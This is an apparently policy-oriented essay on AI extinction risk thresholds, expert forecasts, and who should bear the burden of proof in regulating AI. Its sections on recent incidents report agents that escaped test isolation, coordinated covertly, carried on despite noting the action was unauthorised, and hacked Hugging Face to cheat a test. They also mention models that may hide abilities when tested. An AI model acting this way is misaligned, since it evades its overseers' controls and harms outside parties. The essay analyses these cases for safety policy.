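AI companies have mostly avoided giving a probability. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, they promised to say which severe risks they would consider intolerable, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts 16 developers among the signatories. Many have since published capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safety measures. For example, a company might tighten security once a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* objects that companies that set these thresholds seem to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm is.

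*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, and urged it to state the greatest probability and severity it would accept. The company's reluctance is understandable, because nobody has reliable estimates to compare with such a limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) deals with this by setting capability thresholds cautiously. For instance, if the danger is a model that can copy itself, the threshold should come several levels before that point.

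Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, want regulators to set numerical limits on risk. Their illustrative limit is 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control, which could lead to extinction, though they don't say over what period. They suggest the same figure for cyberattacks that threaten national security, so their limit doesn't become stricter as the number of possible deaths rises. The table shows what several of these figures would mean if a government applied them to human extinction.

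| Probability | Where it comes from | Expected deaths, if applied to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | Aaronson's Faust parameter | 160 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | Petrol vapour, U.S. Supreme Court | 8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | "Unacceptable" for British nuclear plants | 800,000 a year |
| 1 in 100,000 | Loss of control, Wasil and colleagues | 80,000 |
| 1 in 1 million a year | "Broadly acceptable" for British nuclear plants | 8,000 a year |
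| 1 in 100 million a year | Russell, in PC Gamer | 80 a year |
| 1 in 1 billion | Chlorinated water, U.S. Supreme Court | 8 |

A newer proposal, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), calls for all developers to share the same minimum standards and starts from expected harm rather than probability alone. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage a success would do, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and each success does $10 million of damage, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI doubles both the attempts and the success rate, the total rises to $40 million, so AI has added $30 million.

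This method works fairly well for cybercrime, which happens often enough to leave records, although Anterola and colleagues describe many of their inputs as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. So the method is least able to produce a limit for the risks that could kill the most people.

### Thirty-five releases

Any limit must also specify what it applies to. Häggström, who declines to give a Faust parameter of his own, warns against applying one to each new model separately. He points out that if 2 per cent were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7 too, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction, the probability of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls below half at the 35th release, to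 49.3 per cent, so humanity would more likely than not be extinct even if every company had stayed within the limit.

The risks may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that all advanced AI is deadly and a 98 per cent chance that none of it is. Surviving the first release would then prove that the rest were safe, and the total risk would stay at 2 per cent however many followed. In reality, the risks are probably partly correlated. A release that goes well is some evidence that the next system is safe, but the evidence is weaker if that system is much more capable than the last.

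Many companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes them for choosing different baselines. If the baseline is the models that rivals already sell, the problem of accumulation gets worse. Each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the one before, so it passes the test and becomes part of the baseline for the next.

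The obvious remedy is to limit the total risk. If the combined risk of 35 independent releases had to stay within 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. A yearly limit like Russell's would be simpler, provided it applied to all companies combined. Under either rule, a careful developer might have to wait because its competitors had already used up the allowance. No company can enforce such a limit on its rivals, so governments would have to do it.

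## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and can the estimates be trusted?

An engineer could have advised Mill's officer on whether the bridge was safe by looking up how often bridges of that design had fallen, calculating the load its beams could bear, or inspecting it for cracks. The first two methods are unavailable for AI, because there is no record of catastrophes and no tested theory predicts how systems much more capable than today's will behave. Most people who want a probability have therefore asked experts for their best guess. The alternative is to inspect the systems that companies have already built, which began to provide some evidence in 2026.

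### What the experts guessed

The best-known estimates come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, before the release of GPT-4. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", who specialise in making predictions and mostly had no special knowledge of AI. They spent months trying to persuade each other, and the organisers offered money for succeeding. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Those figures amount to about 30 million and 240 million expected deaths.

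The forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less. The lowest quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few people changed their minds, despite the money.

Surveys have covered many more people, but in less depth. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Critics worry about non-response bias, since researchers who were anxious about AI may have been more likely to reply.

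Experts still disagreed in 2026 about how likely an AI catastrophe was. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reported "astonishingly little agreement" and cited a study in which a "concerned" group put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 25 per cent and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. A government that believed the concerned group would expect 250 times as many deaths as one that believed the sceptics.

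### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think these forecasts are too unreliable to guide policy. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by pointing to similar events in the past, reasoning from a trusted theory, or having a good record of prediction. They find that none of these works for extinction by AI.

Insurers predict whether a driver will crash from how often similar drivers have crashed, and choosing a different set of drivers might change their answer by about 20 per cent. For human extinction, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

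A theory can sometimes be used to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity will occur, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The future of AI depends on inventions nobody has made yet and on how companies and governments respond to them, and there is no reliable equation for either.

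The remaining reason to trust the estimates is the forecasters' own records. Superforecasters have done well at predicting political events a year or so ahead, but this skill may not carry over to predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also show that a forecaster can have a good record despite a serious fault. They imagine two forecasters who always know an event's true probability. One reports it exactly, while the other never gives a figure below 1 per cent, even when the true probability is one in a million. Such rare events make up so little of the record that telling the two apart with confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

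They suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. One popular scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which gives unsure forecasters a reason to choose higher numbers. The point about researchers is plausible, but the point about penalties is weaker for extinction, because nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

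Numbers can also give politicians a false sense of understanding. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of disaster at only 15 per cent. If the disaster killed everyone alive, a 15 per cent chance would mean 1.2 billion expected deaths.

Much of this criticism is convincing. It would be foolish to restrict a company because a panel's median had risen from 0.9 to 1.1 per cent. But Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say governments should reject policies that restrict AI development, which they think are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, a reader of AI Snake Oil, which published the essay, asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. If the forecasts are worthless, they can't show that the danger is small either.

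*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities because they let people check who has been right about AI progress. This is true of predictions that can be checked every year, such as whether a model will pass some test, and Narayanan and Kapoor welcome those if they are precise enough. But it doesn't help with extinction, because someone who correctly predicted every new model for ten years might still be badly wrong about whether one of them will kill everyone.

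Another reader pointed out that a forecast of extinction already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. If astronomers saw a large asteroid approaching and were sure that a rocket would deflect it, they would put the chance of disaster near zero, but cancelling the rocket for that reason would be absurd. A superforecaster who put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38 per cent may have assumed that governments would regulate it. If so, the low figure is not an argument against regulation.

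### How much can an uncertain range settle?

Lohn suggests asking for more than one number. He imagines a six-sided die on which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the chance of rolling a star as 1/3, since one of the three faces you have seen has a star. Lohn instead uses two figures. Your "belief" in a star is 1/6, because the evidence positively supports a star on only one of the six faces. The "plausibility" of a star is 4/6, because the evidence rules out a star on only two faces. The gap between the two figures is due to ignorance about the other three faces.

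Two experts who both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent may have very different amounts of evidence. One might have strong evidence, 25 per cent of it for catastrophe and 75 per cent against. The other might have hardly any, with a belief of 0.1 per cent in catastrophe, 0.3 per cent in safety and ignorance about the remaining 99.6 per cent. The ratio is one to three in both cases, but only the first expert has ascertained much. Lohn's two extra questions, about the strength of the evidence for and against catastrophe, would reveal the difference, but the answers wouldn't settle how a government should respond to the second expert's estimate.

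A government can make some decisions without knowing which estimate is right, even when the estimates range widely. Suppose we know only that the probability of extinction is between 0.01 and 10 per cent. In a world of 8 billion people, that means between 800,000 and 800 million expected deaths, so a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save between 80,000 and 80 million lives in expectation. If compulsory safety tests did this but caused 1,000 deaths by delaying some medicines, they would be worthwhile anywhere in the range. No probability in the range would justify a measure that caused 100 million deaths for the same reduction in risk.

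Other decisions do depend on the probability of catastrophe. In the earlier example, delaying medical progress by a year led to a million deaths. If the delay removed a tenth of the risk, it would be expected to save more lives than it lost only if that probability was above 0.125 per cent. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert both gave higher estimates, so both should favour the delay, while Lohn's sceptics, at 0.1 per cent, should narrowly oppose it. If the delay removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 1.25 per cent, and the median superforecaster should oppose it too. How much a restriction would reduce the risk therefore matters as much as how likely the catastrophe is, but few of the forecasts address that question.

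The range of estimates is less helpful on the threshold reading. If the minimum probability for coercion is 1 in 100,000, every estimate exceeds it. If the minimum is 1 per cent, some estimates are above it and others below, so the range doesn't show whether the risk is high enough for coercion.

The ends of the range also need justification. Narayanan and Kapoor could ask why the bottom is 0.01 per cent instead of one in a billion. At one in a billion, even the safety tests would cause more deaths than they prevented. A lower limit without evidence would be little better than the promise of Pascal's mugger. So the range is useful only if something about real AI systems makes the danger more than merely possible.

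### The attack on Hugging Face

The most striking evidence so far comes from an accident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It had relaxed their usual safeguards and isolated them on virtual computers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models got onto the internet anyway and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat by getting the answers to the test, as Willison explains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026).

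The trouble had started in May, when agents (copies of a model working on their own tasks) began leaving each other messages during training, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. One team noticed some of this late that month. The managers who handled a security problem on 5 July didn't realise what it meant, and the tests resumed after some repairs. By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet. They shared what they discovered, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm". Some noted in their written reasoning that attacking another company might be unauthorised, but went ahead anyway. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

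The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and nobody was hurt. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they wanted to harm anyone. Most of the problems they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and they rarely gave up. Many had found the answer days earlier but misunderstood how the company would mark the test, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for no benefit.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls this the first publicly known case of autonomous AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) reports that by November legal scholars were debating what the case revealed about how governments should respond.

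For a loss-of-control catastrophe to happen, an AI system would have to act against its makers' wishes, get past their controls, be able to kill people on a vast scale, and do so before anyone stopped it. The attack on Hugging Face shows that the first two can happen, which a sceptic could once have dismissed as speculation, and that a leading company can take weeks to notice. But it provides little evidence about whether such a system could kill billions of people, and OpenAI did stop the tests and lock the model away once it understood what was going on.

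The attack also has some bearing on misuse. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones anyone can download, to be as capable soon. A criminal could run a downloaded model without the developer's safeguards, and it could do harm just by following instructions. That makes serious cyberattacks more likely, but stealing data is very different from causing mass death.

OpenAI tightened its controls after July, but a research model still gained limited internet access in September, so the new controls evidently had gaps. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days. The pause is mildly reassuring, because it shows that a developer will sometimes stop work when it finds a problem.

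### Why the incidents don't produce a rate

Anthropic has published enough figures to try estimating how often AI systems misbehave by counting incidents like these. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have reached the internet. They found three of the four cases of unauthorised access that the company later disclosed to investors. After discovering the fourth, which the search had missed, they scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

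Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a much higher rate when it gave a model called Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five.

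All three rates come from one company's models, but they differ by a factor of about 25 million, because most of the 481 million transcripts gave a model no opportunity to attack anybody. This is a small example of Narayanan and Kapoor's difficulty about past events. If it is this hard to choose a comparison for something that has already happened several times, it will be harder still for extinction. Similarly, the blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the people AI has killed so far would probably suggest a tiny risk of extinction, but only from present technology, while people are worried about future technology.

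The incidents can still change a reasonable person's estimate. Suppose someone thought there was a 1 per cent chance that advanced AI would prove uncontrollable, and that something like the Hugging Face attack was five times as likely if that was true as if it was false. After the attack, she should raise her estimate to about 4.8 per cent. Someone who started at 0.01 per cent and accepted the same factor of five should raise hers to about 0.05 per cent, so the two would still differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. Someone who had always expected harmless systems to cheat on hard tests would hardly change her estimate.

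This may be why incidents haven't settled the argument. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks humanity may not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person. Benton was about to join METR, which evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems, and called it "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic hadn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. Someone less worried could cite a scan of 481 million transcripts as evidence of more than luck, though the scan covered only past events and an earlier search had missed a case.

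### Safe because they are weak

Examining AI systems directly is more informative than polling experts who have never examined them. The closest thing to such an inspection is METR's work on Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that dangerous hidden goals in its models are "very unlikely" and that the expected harm from the misbehaviour the company knows about is "low". It also lists ways these conclusions could be wrong, such as that models might be hiding abilities or might behave well because they can tell that someone is testing them.

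Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on the company's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

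If METR is right, the models of July 2026 were safe only because they were weak, so their record is no reason to expect stronger models to be safe. The models are also improving quickly. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

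Neither METR nor Anthropic put a number on "low", so their agreement doesn't show that the risk was below any limit regulators have set for reactors or aircraft. It is still more useful to a government than a poll, because the reviewers gave a specific reason for thinking the models safe, and later tests can show whether that reason still holds.

Outsiders can do this only if they see the evidence. After the attack on Hugging Face, executives at other AI companies had to demand details from OpenAI, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The full report appeared five weeks after OpenAI admitted its involvement. Anthropic gave METR much more access for its study of how fast AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most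 of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. That is a respectable reason, since faster competitors might increase the danger, but it means that developers know more about the danger than the legislators who must decide whether to stop them.

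## Who has to prove what?

If a man on trial for murder in England says he killed in self-defence, he has to point to some evidence of this, such as a witness who saw the other man raise a knife. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did not act in self-defence. If the jurors can't tell who attacked whom, they have to acquit him.

In a criminal trial, the defendant may have to produce some evidence, but the prosecution carries the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The prosecution must also meet a very high standard of proof, meaning that its evidence must be very strong. People arguing about AI often confuse these three requirements. Someone who wants to put the burden on AI companies may mean that the companies should hand over their test results, that governments should stop them whenever the results are unclear, or that they should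 have to be practically certain their systems are safe. A government could demand the results and still let a company go ahead when they were unclear.

People also confuse the standard of proof with the size of the risk. A surgeon may be almost certain, from thousands of past operations, that a procedure has a low risk of killing the patient, such as one in a hundred. In the benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court asked the regulator to show only that a significant risk more likely than not existed, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 could count as significant.

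### The case for making regulators prove danger

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill wrote that in practical matters the burden of proof "is supposed to be with those who are against liberty". He compared this with a murder trial, where the accuser has to prove guilt, and with a dispute over whether the Siege of Troy took place, where those who think it did have to produce their evidence first. He thought people already accepted this rule, and complained that they wouldn't apply it to women.

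In the same passage Mill mentioned "the strictest proof", which would exclude all doubt. He had in mind people who faced a "double presumption", because they wanted both to take away women's freedom and to treat women worse than men. A law that restricts all developers of powerful AI on the same terms has only the presumption of liberty against it, so the passage doesn't support an AI company that wants to hold regulators to the strictest proof.

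Mill applied that presumption even to conduct that affects other people. In *Principles of Political Economy*, he wrote that the onus "always lies on the defenders of legal prohibitions", and that a "merely constructive or presumptive injury" would not justify one. He argued that people who can't act on their own judgement lose some of their ability to judge. Later in the chapter, in a passage quoted by FEE, an American free-market foundation, he said that anyone who recommends government interference should make "a strong case" for it.

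In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg also relies on a "general presumption against coercion". He uses it to oppose laws against private sexual conduct between consenting adults, which puts no bystander at risk.

Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, advocates a version for technology called permissionless innovation. He would let people try new inventions unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society, and would deal with any other problems as they arise. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin take a similar view in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written for ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation. They argue that the vast majority of inventions are beneficial and carry little risk, so governments shouldn't give up concrete benefits because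 of speculative harms.

This is a good reason not to panic about inventions in general, but it is much weaker when an invention's makers warn that it might kill everyone, which few inventors have ever said. The benefits of future AI are also partly speculative, since a cure that a later system may discover is no more concrete than a disaster it may cause.

Chisholm makes a more modest demand in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, published in October 2026. He says lawmakers who want a rule before anyone gets hurt should name the danger, show why current law can't deal with it, and tailor the remedy to it. He thinks regulators are too cautious by nature, because they face hearings and headlines if they approve a drug that kills someone, but nobody can identify the people who died waiting for a drug they delayed. Supporters of AI regulation can easily meet part of his demand,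 since they can name the danger and no lawsuit can remedy an extinction, but they still need evidence that the danger is real.

### Does the presumption protect companies?

Powers, Faden and Saghai (2012), in *Liberty, Mill, and the Framework of Public Health Ethics*, deny that Mill held a general presumption of liberty. On their interpretation of *On Liberty*, he gave some liberties, such as freedom of conscience, absolute protection and gave other choices a presumption that society could overcome. He gave many marketplace choices no presumption at all, because he defended free trade only for its good results. If they are right, a government deciding whether to regulate an AI product would only have to compare the results of regulating it with those of leaving it alone.

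They are right that Mill defended free trade by pointing to its results. But they treat his register of poison buyers as ordinary trade regulation, whereas Mill thought that restricting the sale of poison infringed the buyer's liberty. In the *Principles* he also put the onus on defenders of prohibitions, without exempting commerce. It seems more accurate to say that the presumption against prohibition is weaker for companies than for individuals. A chemist whom the law keeps from her research may lose some of her powers of judgement, as Mill feared, and so may a company's employees, but the company itself has no such powers.

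Henry Sidgwick, also a utilitarian, disagreed with Mill about the standard of proof in *The Principles of Political Economy*. He couldn't see why a presumptive injury should never justify interference, and thought the presumption needed only to be strong enough to outweigh the direct and indirect harm of coercion. His standard is more sensible for AI because an extinction that hasn't happened yet can only be a presumptive injury. Under Mill's wording, taken strictly, no one could act to prevent it until it was too late.

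### The case for making developers prove safety

Häggström believes the present risk of extinction is well into double-digit percentages. He accepts that others may dispute this, but thinks that before developers release a system, they should have to show convincingly that the risk is small.

He compares them with the physicists who built the first atomic bomb, some of whom wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but their report, dated 1946, a year after the first test, ended by calling further work "highly desirable". When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it similarly reported that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and that the risks needed more research. No catastrophe followed in either case, but neither group had shown beforehand that it was safe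 to go ahead.

The presumption of liberty gives AI developers a weaker defence than it gives a man drinking alone at home. The drinker himself suffers if society is wrong to leave him alone, but wrongly leaving the developers alone harms bystanders, who have done nothing to lose the benefit of the doubt. The presumption in the developers' favour therefore has to rest on the value of their work and on distrust of officials, rather than on the idea that people should be free to make their own mistakes.

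Developers also hold most of the evidence about their systems. A company shouldn't win an argument because evidence is missing if it is withholding that evidence. Similarly, when someone destroys documents before a trial, courts sometimes let the jury assume that the documents would have hurt that person's case. This is a strong argument for making developers disclose what they know, but it doesn't show that they should lose if they disclose everything and the danger is still unclear.

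A better argument for making them lose in that case is that extinction can't be undone or compensated, whereas a government that wrongly stops a safe project can let it restart next year. This difference is real but smaller than it looks, because the deaths of patients while a useful project is on hold are also irreversible.

In some industries, companies already bear the burden of proof. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate from late 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out that anyone who wants to sell medicines or aircraft must first satisfy independent experts that they are safe enough. He said that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects, had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. That figure is far too high, but the true history supports his argument better. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, very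 few of them American, because Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. She didn't know that the drug caused birth defects, so it would have gone on sale if she had needed to prove that it did.

### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules which hold that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay preventing serious or irreversible harm. The rules differ widely in what they demand. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that a lack of "full scientific certainty" should not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They rejected certainty as the standard of proof but left open who should carry the burden. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin,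 declared that the burden should fall on whoever proposes the activity. An even stricter version would forbid the activity until science shows that the damage "will not occur", a higher standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) argues that the precautionary principle is already a general principle of international law. Together with the human right to life, the authors say, it obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how probable that is. This claim is much stronger than a follower of Mill needs, since Mill's principle never requires coercion. It is also open to challenge because, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, lawyers still debate the exact legal content of the precautionary principle. Even a state with a duty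 to regulate AI might not have to make developers prove that their systems are safe. It could inspect the systems itself and take on the burden of finding the danger.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose criticism Broughel endorses, finds strict versions of the precautionary principle incoherent because caution has risks too. A rule against taking any risk with people's health would forbid both selling a new medicine, because it might have side effects, and withholding it, because patients might die without it. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein proposed a narrower Anti-Catastrophe Principle for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under it, governments should guard against the worst outcome while considering what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create.

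Sunstein's principle suits AI better than a general rule of caution, because it leaves ordinary risks, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, to ordinary methods. But it is hard to apply when the precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. If Broughel is right that a ban could leave AI development to rogue states, extinction is the worst outcome with or without a ban, so trying to avoid the worst outcome doesn't help the government choose. It has to judge which course makes extinction more likely, which requires at least a rough comparison of the probabilities.

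### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is Tegmark, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only when scientists broadly agreed that the work would be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it (*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The signatories were politically mixed and included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI; Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; and Prince Harry (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

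The signatories put the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, since they would keep the work illegal for as long as scientists disagreed about its safety. Mill could accept this as a way of preventing harm, if the danger were serious enough. The demand for public support is harder to reconcile with his principle, because it would keep the ban in place even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was perfectly safe and voters merely disliked the idea. Public support would matter more if "safely" meant only that the remaining risk was small, since voters could then reasonably decide whether to accept it.

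Tegmark's opponent in the podcast debate was Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy. The blogger thezvi recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball would have kept quiet about a statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He worried about a ban "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how research would continue. In the debate, he said researchers can't find out whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it. He argued that if the law let only one approved group do this, its monopoly could be dangerous too. He also expected any legal definition of superintelligence to catch useful systems, such as one that solved the outstanding problems of mathematics without threatening anybody.

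Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons, and require companies to show that their products won't cause them. Ball feared that industries threatened by AI would lobby to add more harms, such as job losses, and use the law to block useful competition. Mill would share this worry, since he refused to protect people from losing out to fair competitors. But the worry is a reason to keep job losses off the list, and it doesn't justify abandoning the list altogether.

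Ball's point about research is harder to answer. Häggström avoids it by asking for proof before release, which lets companies build and study a system first. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so a rule that applies only at release could come too late. Requiring proof before any work begins, however, could prevent researchers from learning what they need to know. Governments could instead require a company to show that it can contain a system before building it, and that the system is safe before selling it.

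### Can anyone prove that AI is safe?

"You can't prove a negative," Ball said in the debate. He pointed out that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer to show that the turbine blades and hundreds of other parts meet technical standards, not to prove that its plane will never crash. One of thezvi's readers wondered whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, could have met the conditions in the superintelligence statement.

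Most people on the other side don't demand certainty either. Thezvi signed the statement but doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Tegmark wants companies to calculate the risk and show that it is below a limit, as the builders of a nuclear reactor must do for a meltdown.

Requiring developers to show that the risk is low, rather than that safety is certain, answers the objection in principle, but they would still struggle to meet that standard. Engineers can calculate the risk of a nuclear meltdown because they know how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI system's goals. Häggström himself gives two reasons why testing can't provide them. The first is that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a system will meet after release. The second is that a system that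 recognises a test may hide what it can do, so testers can trust the results only if they already know that it isn't deceiving them.

Häggström's own rule requires developers to show that the risk is small. If no existing method can show this, the rule amounts to a ban on releasing the most capable systems until someone invents a better method. That may be the right policy, but the rule's supporters should explain why a ban is justified.

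### Proof that comes too late

Ball told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". He would like to regulate AI the way Americans have regulated most technologies. People start using an invention, courts make companies pay for the harm it does, and officials gradually turn that experience into standards. In the debate he expected this to take a decade or more. When Tegmark asked whether the standards might come after superintelligence, Ball agreed that they might.

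He also conceded that lawsuits are a poor remedy for the largest risks. If a company's model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt the company and still recover only a small part of their losses. Tegmark added that learning from mistakes worked well for fire and cars, which killed people before anyone thought of fire codes and seat belts, but that nobody proposes to learn about hydrogen bombs by selling them in supermarkets.

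Broughel makes a more formal case for waiting. He compares prevention with resilience, his term for relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with problems as they appear. Resilience does better in four of his eight scenarios and prevention is never clearly better, so he makes resilience the default. But counting scenarios treats them all as equally likely and equally serious, which gives extinction the same weight as a future in which AI turns out to be harmless. Resilience also can't cope with extinction, because it depends on people surviving to respond.

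Broughel admits that waiting may not work for existential risks, but presumes there will be early signs of trouble. The attack on Hugging Face looks like such a sign. How useful early signs are depends on the standard of proof. Someone who insists on proof that AI can kill billions of people will dismiss every smaller incident as irrelevant.

Ball has been more open to persuasion. In 2024 he opposed a Californian AI safety bill because he doubted that the models of the time were leading towards biological weapons. But he said a model capable of careful, step-by-step reasoning would change his mind. OpenAI released one that September, and he later supported a narrower law. Other sceptics who want regulators to carry the burden of proof could also say in advance what evidence would satisfy them. If only a disaster would satisfy them, the evidence would arrive too late to use.

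### Letting the cost of mistakes set the standard

A government deciding whether to restrict a project can make two mistakes. It can permit a project that turns out to be disastrous, or restrict one that would have been safe. Call the loss from wrongly permitting it *L*, the loss from wrongly restricting it *K*, and the probability that it would be disastrous *p*. If restriction is certain to prevent the disaster, permitting the project has an expected loss of *pL* and restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*K*. Restriction is therefore the better choice when

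*p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*).

The same formula makes sense of the standards of proof courts use. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In a dispute over an unpaid bill, a mistake in either direction is about equally bad, so a probability above 50 per cent is enough.

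Now suppose that wrongly permitting an AI project would be 999 times worse than wrongly restricting it, so that *K* is 1 and *L* is 999. The government should then restrict the project when the probability of disaster is above 0.1 per cent. At exactly that probability, both choices have an expected loss of 0.999. The reasoning is the same as in a criminal trial, although a 0.1 per cent chance of guilt would be far too low to justify a conviction.

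Under this standard, the burden of proof decides only cases where nobody can say whether the probability is above or below the threshold. Estimates vary so widely that some cases will be like this. Lohn's sceptics, for example, put the probability exactly at the threshold. Ball said 0.01 per cent when the debate's host pressed him for a number, though The Cognitive Revolution reports that he later admitted making it up on the spot.

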